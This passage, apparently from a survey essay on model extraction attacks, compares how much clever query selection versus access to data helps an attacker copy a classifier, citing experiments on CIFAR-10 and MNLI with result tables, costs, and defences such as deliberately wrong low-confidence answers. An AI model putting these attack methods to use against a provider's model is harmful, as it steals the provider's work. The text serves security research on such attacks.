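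Training all layers of the victims removed most of the difference. Agreement was then 93% to 94% for three of the ResNets, 94% for ViT-S/16 and 91% for ViT-B/16. On this dataset at least, the risk seems to come mainly from the victim's accuracy. A provider could reduce the risk by selling a less accurate classifier, but that is an unattractive defence.

### Better queries or better data?

Chandrasekaran and colleagues argue that improvements in active learning translate directly into better extraction attacks. In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) doubt that clever queries explain the reported efficiency of attacks on neural networks. If clever queries were the explanation, the same techniques should make ordinary active learning equally efficient. But they report that sophisticated active learning methods improve results on CIFAR-10 by at most 7% when the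 learner has labels for 5% of the dataset, and by at most 5% when it has labels for 10%. They attribute most of the reported efficiency to data attackers already have.

Attackers in the experiments had different shares of the victim's training data. The tasks were CIFAR-10 image classification and MNLI, in which a language model judges how two sentences are logically related. The victim returned its full confidence values, and success was measured by the stolen model's accuracy on the original task.

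| Attacker's data | CIFAR-10 accuracy | MNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the training set | 79.21% | 77.85% |
| 50% of the training set | 92.09% | 81.94% |
| Victim itself | 95.54% | 83.64% |

They then let the attackers add queries from other sources, such as random images or photographs from other datasets, up to the size of the original training set. On CIFAR-10 this improved the accuracy of an attacker with 1% of the training data by up to 50%. With half of the training data, the gain was at most 1.4%.

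In another experiment, the victim gave plausible but wrong answers whenever its confidence in an input was low. This removed most of the benefit of the additional queries, and some attackers did worse than if they had sent none. The effect was weaker for MNLI when the attacker used text from Wikipedia, which resembles the real data. So attacks with unrelated inputs work only if the victim's answers to those inputs contain information about its behaviour on ordinary ones. A provider could defend itself this way, but it would mislead customers who send unusual inputs.

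Shafran and colleagues also trained the attacker's model on the true labels instead of the victim's answers. The results were nearly the same, and training was no faster with the victim's answers. They conclude that an attacker with suitable data gets only labelling from the victim, which may be cheaper elsewhere. Hired annotators would label all of CIFAR-10 for about \$2,400 or less. An attack called DFME generates its own inputs and makes 20 million queries, so it is cheaper than the annotators only if each query costs less than \$0.00012. At Amazon's rate of \$0.0001, it would cost \$2,000, saving at most about \$400.

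The strongest reply is that these experiments mostly vary the attacker's data, whereas active learning theory takes the data as given and counts labels. The attackers with only training data picked their queries at random, so their results cannot show how much a better choice from the same data would save. The comparison with true labels is also less informative than it looks, because the inputs came from the victim's training set, where its answers probably almost always match the true labels. An attacker who wants fidelity must also copy the victim's mistakes, which annotators' labels would not reveal. Shafran and colleagues accept that the victim may be the cheapest source of labels in fields such as medicine.

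A fair test of a query strategy has to change only the choice of queries, but published attacks rarely allow such comparisons. Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed 47 attacks on image classifiers and sorted the papers by what the attacker knows. The largest group of comparable attacks contained at most 11 papers. Many papers didn't report whether the surrogate was pretrained, and the stated number of queries was often a budget the researchers had set, not the number the attack needed.

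*Attackers Can Do Better* contains a more direct test. The attacker had 45,000 images from a public image generator and chose 10,000 of them either at random or by active learning. The table also includes random choices from the two photograph collections. The surrogate was always a pretrained ResNet-18.

| Source of 10,000 queries | SimpleNet | ResNet-34, from scratch | ResNet-34, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
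| Generated images, random | 72.86% | 73.40% | 70.63% |
| Generated images, active learning | 76.14% | 78.55% | 75.61% |
| CINIC-10, random | 83.23% | 84.69% | 86.38% |
| Victim's training images, random | 89.95% | 91.01% | 92.31% |

Active learning raised fidelity by 3 to 5 points, while real photographs of the same classes raised it by 10 to 16 and the victim's own training images by 17 to 22. In this experiment, active learning therefore helped the attacker, as Chandrasekaran and colleagues argue, but data mattered more, as Shafran and colleagues argue. With 1,000 or 5,000 queries, active learning changed fidelity by between −2 and +3 points. Oliynyk and colleagues suggest that a surrogate trained on so few labels could not identify useful images. Small differences may also be due to chance, since one of the randomly chosen sets gave lower fidelity with 20,000 queries than with 5,000.

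These results also weaken the claim that attackers have to pay for good data. Public photographs and an image generator were enough to make a fairly good copy, while earlier attacks without real images typically made millions of queries. But the attacker can easily misjudge how good such a copy is. After 45,000 queries, the surrogate of SimpleNet agreed with its victim on 91% of generated images but only 79% of real test images, so the attacker would overestimate it. With CINIC-10, the attacker would underestimate the copy, because agreement was 76% on the attacker's own images and 88% on the test images.

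The experiments showed no sign of exponential savings. If the disagreement rate fell exponentially with the number of queries, doubling the queries would roughly square it, from 24% to about 6% for SimpleNet. Doubling them from 10,000 to 20,000 with active learning reduced it only to 22%. The difference between generated and real images may account for much of the remaining disagreement, so choosing the queries from photographs like those used to measure fidelity would be a cleaner test.
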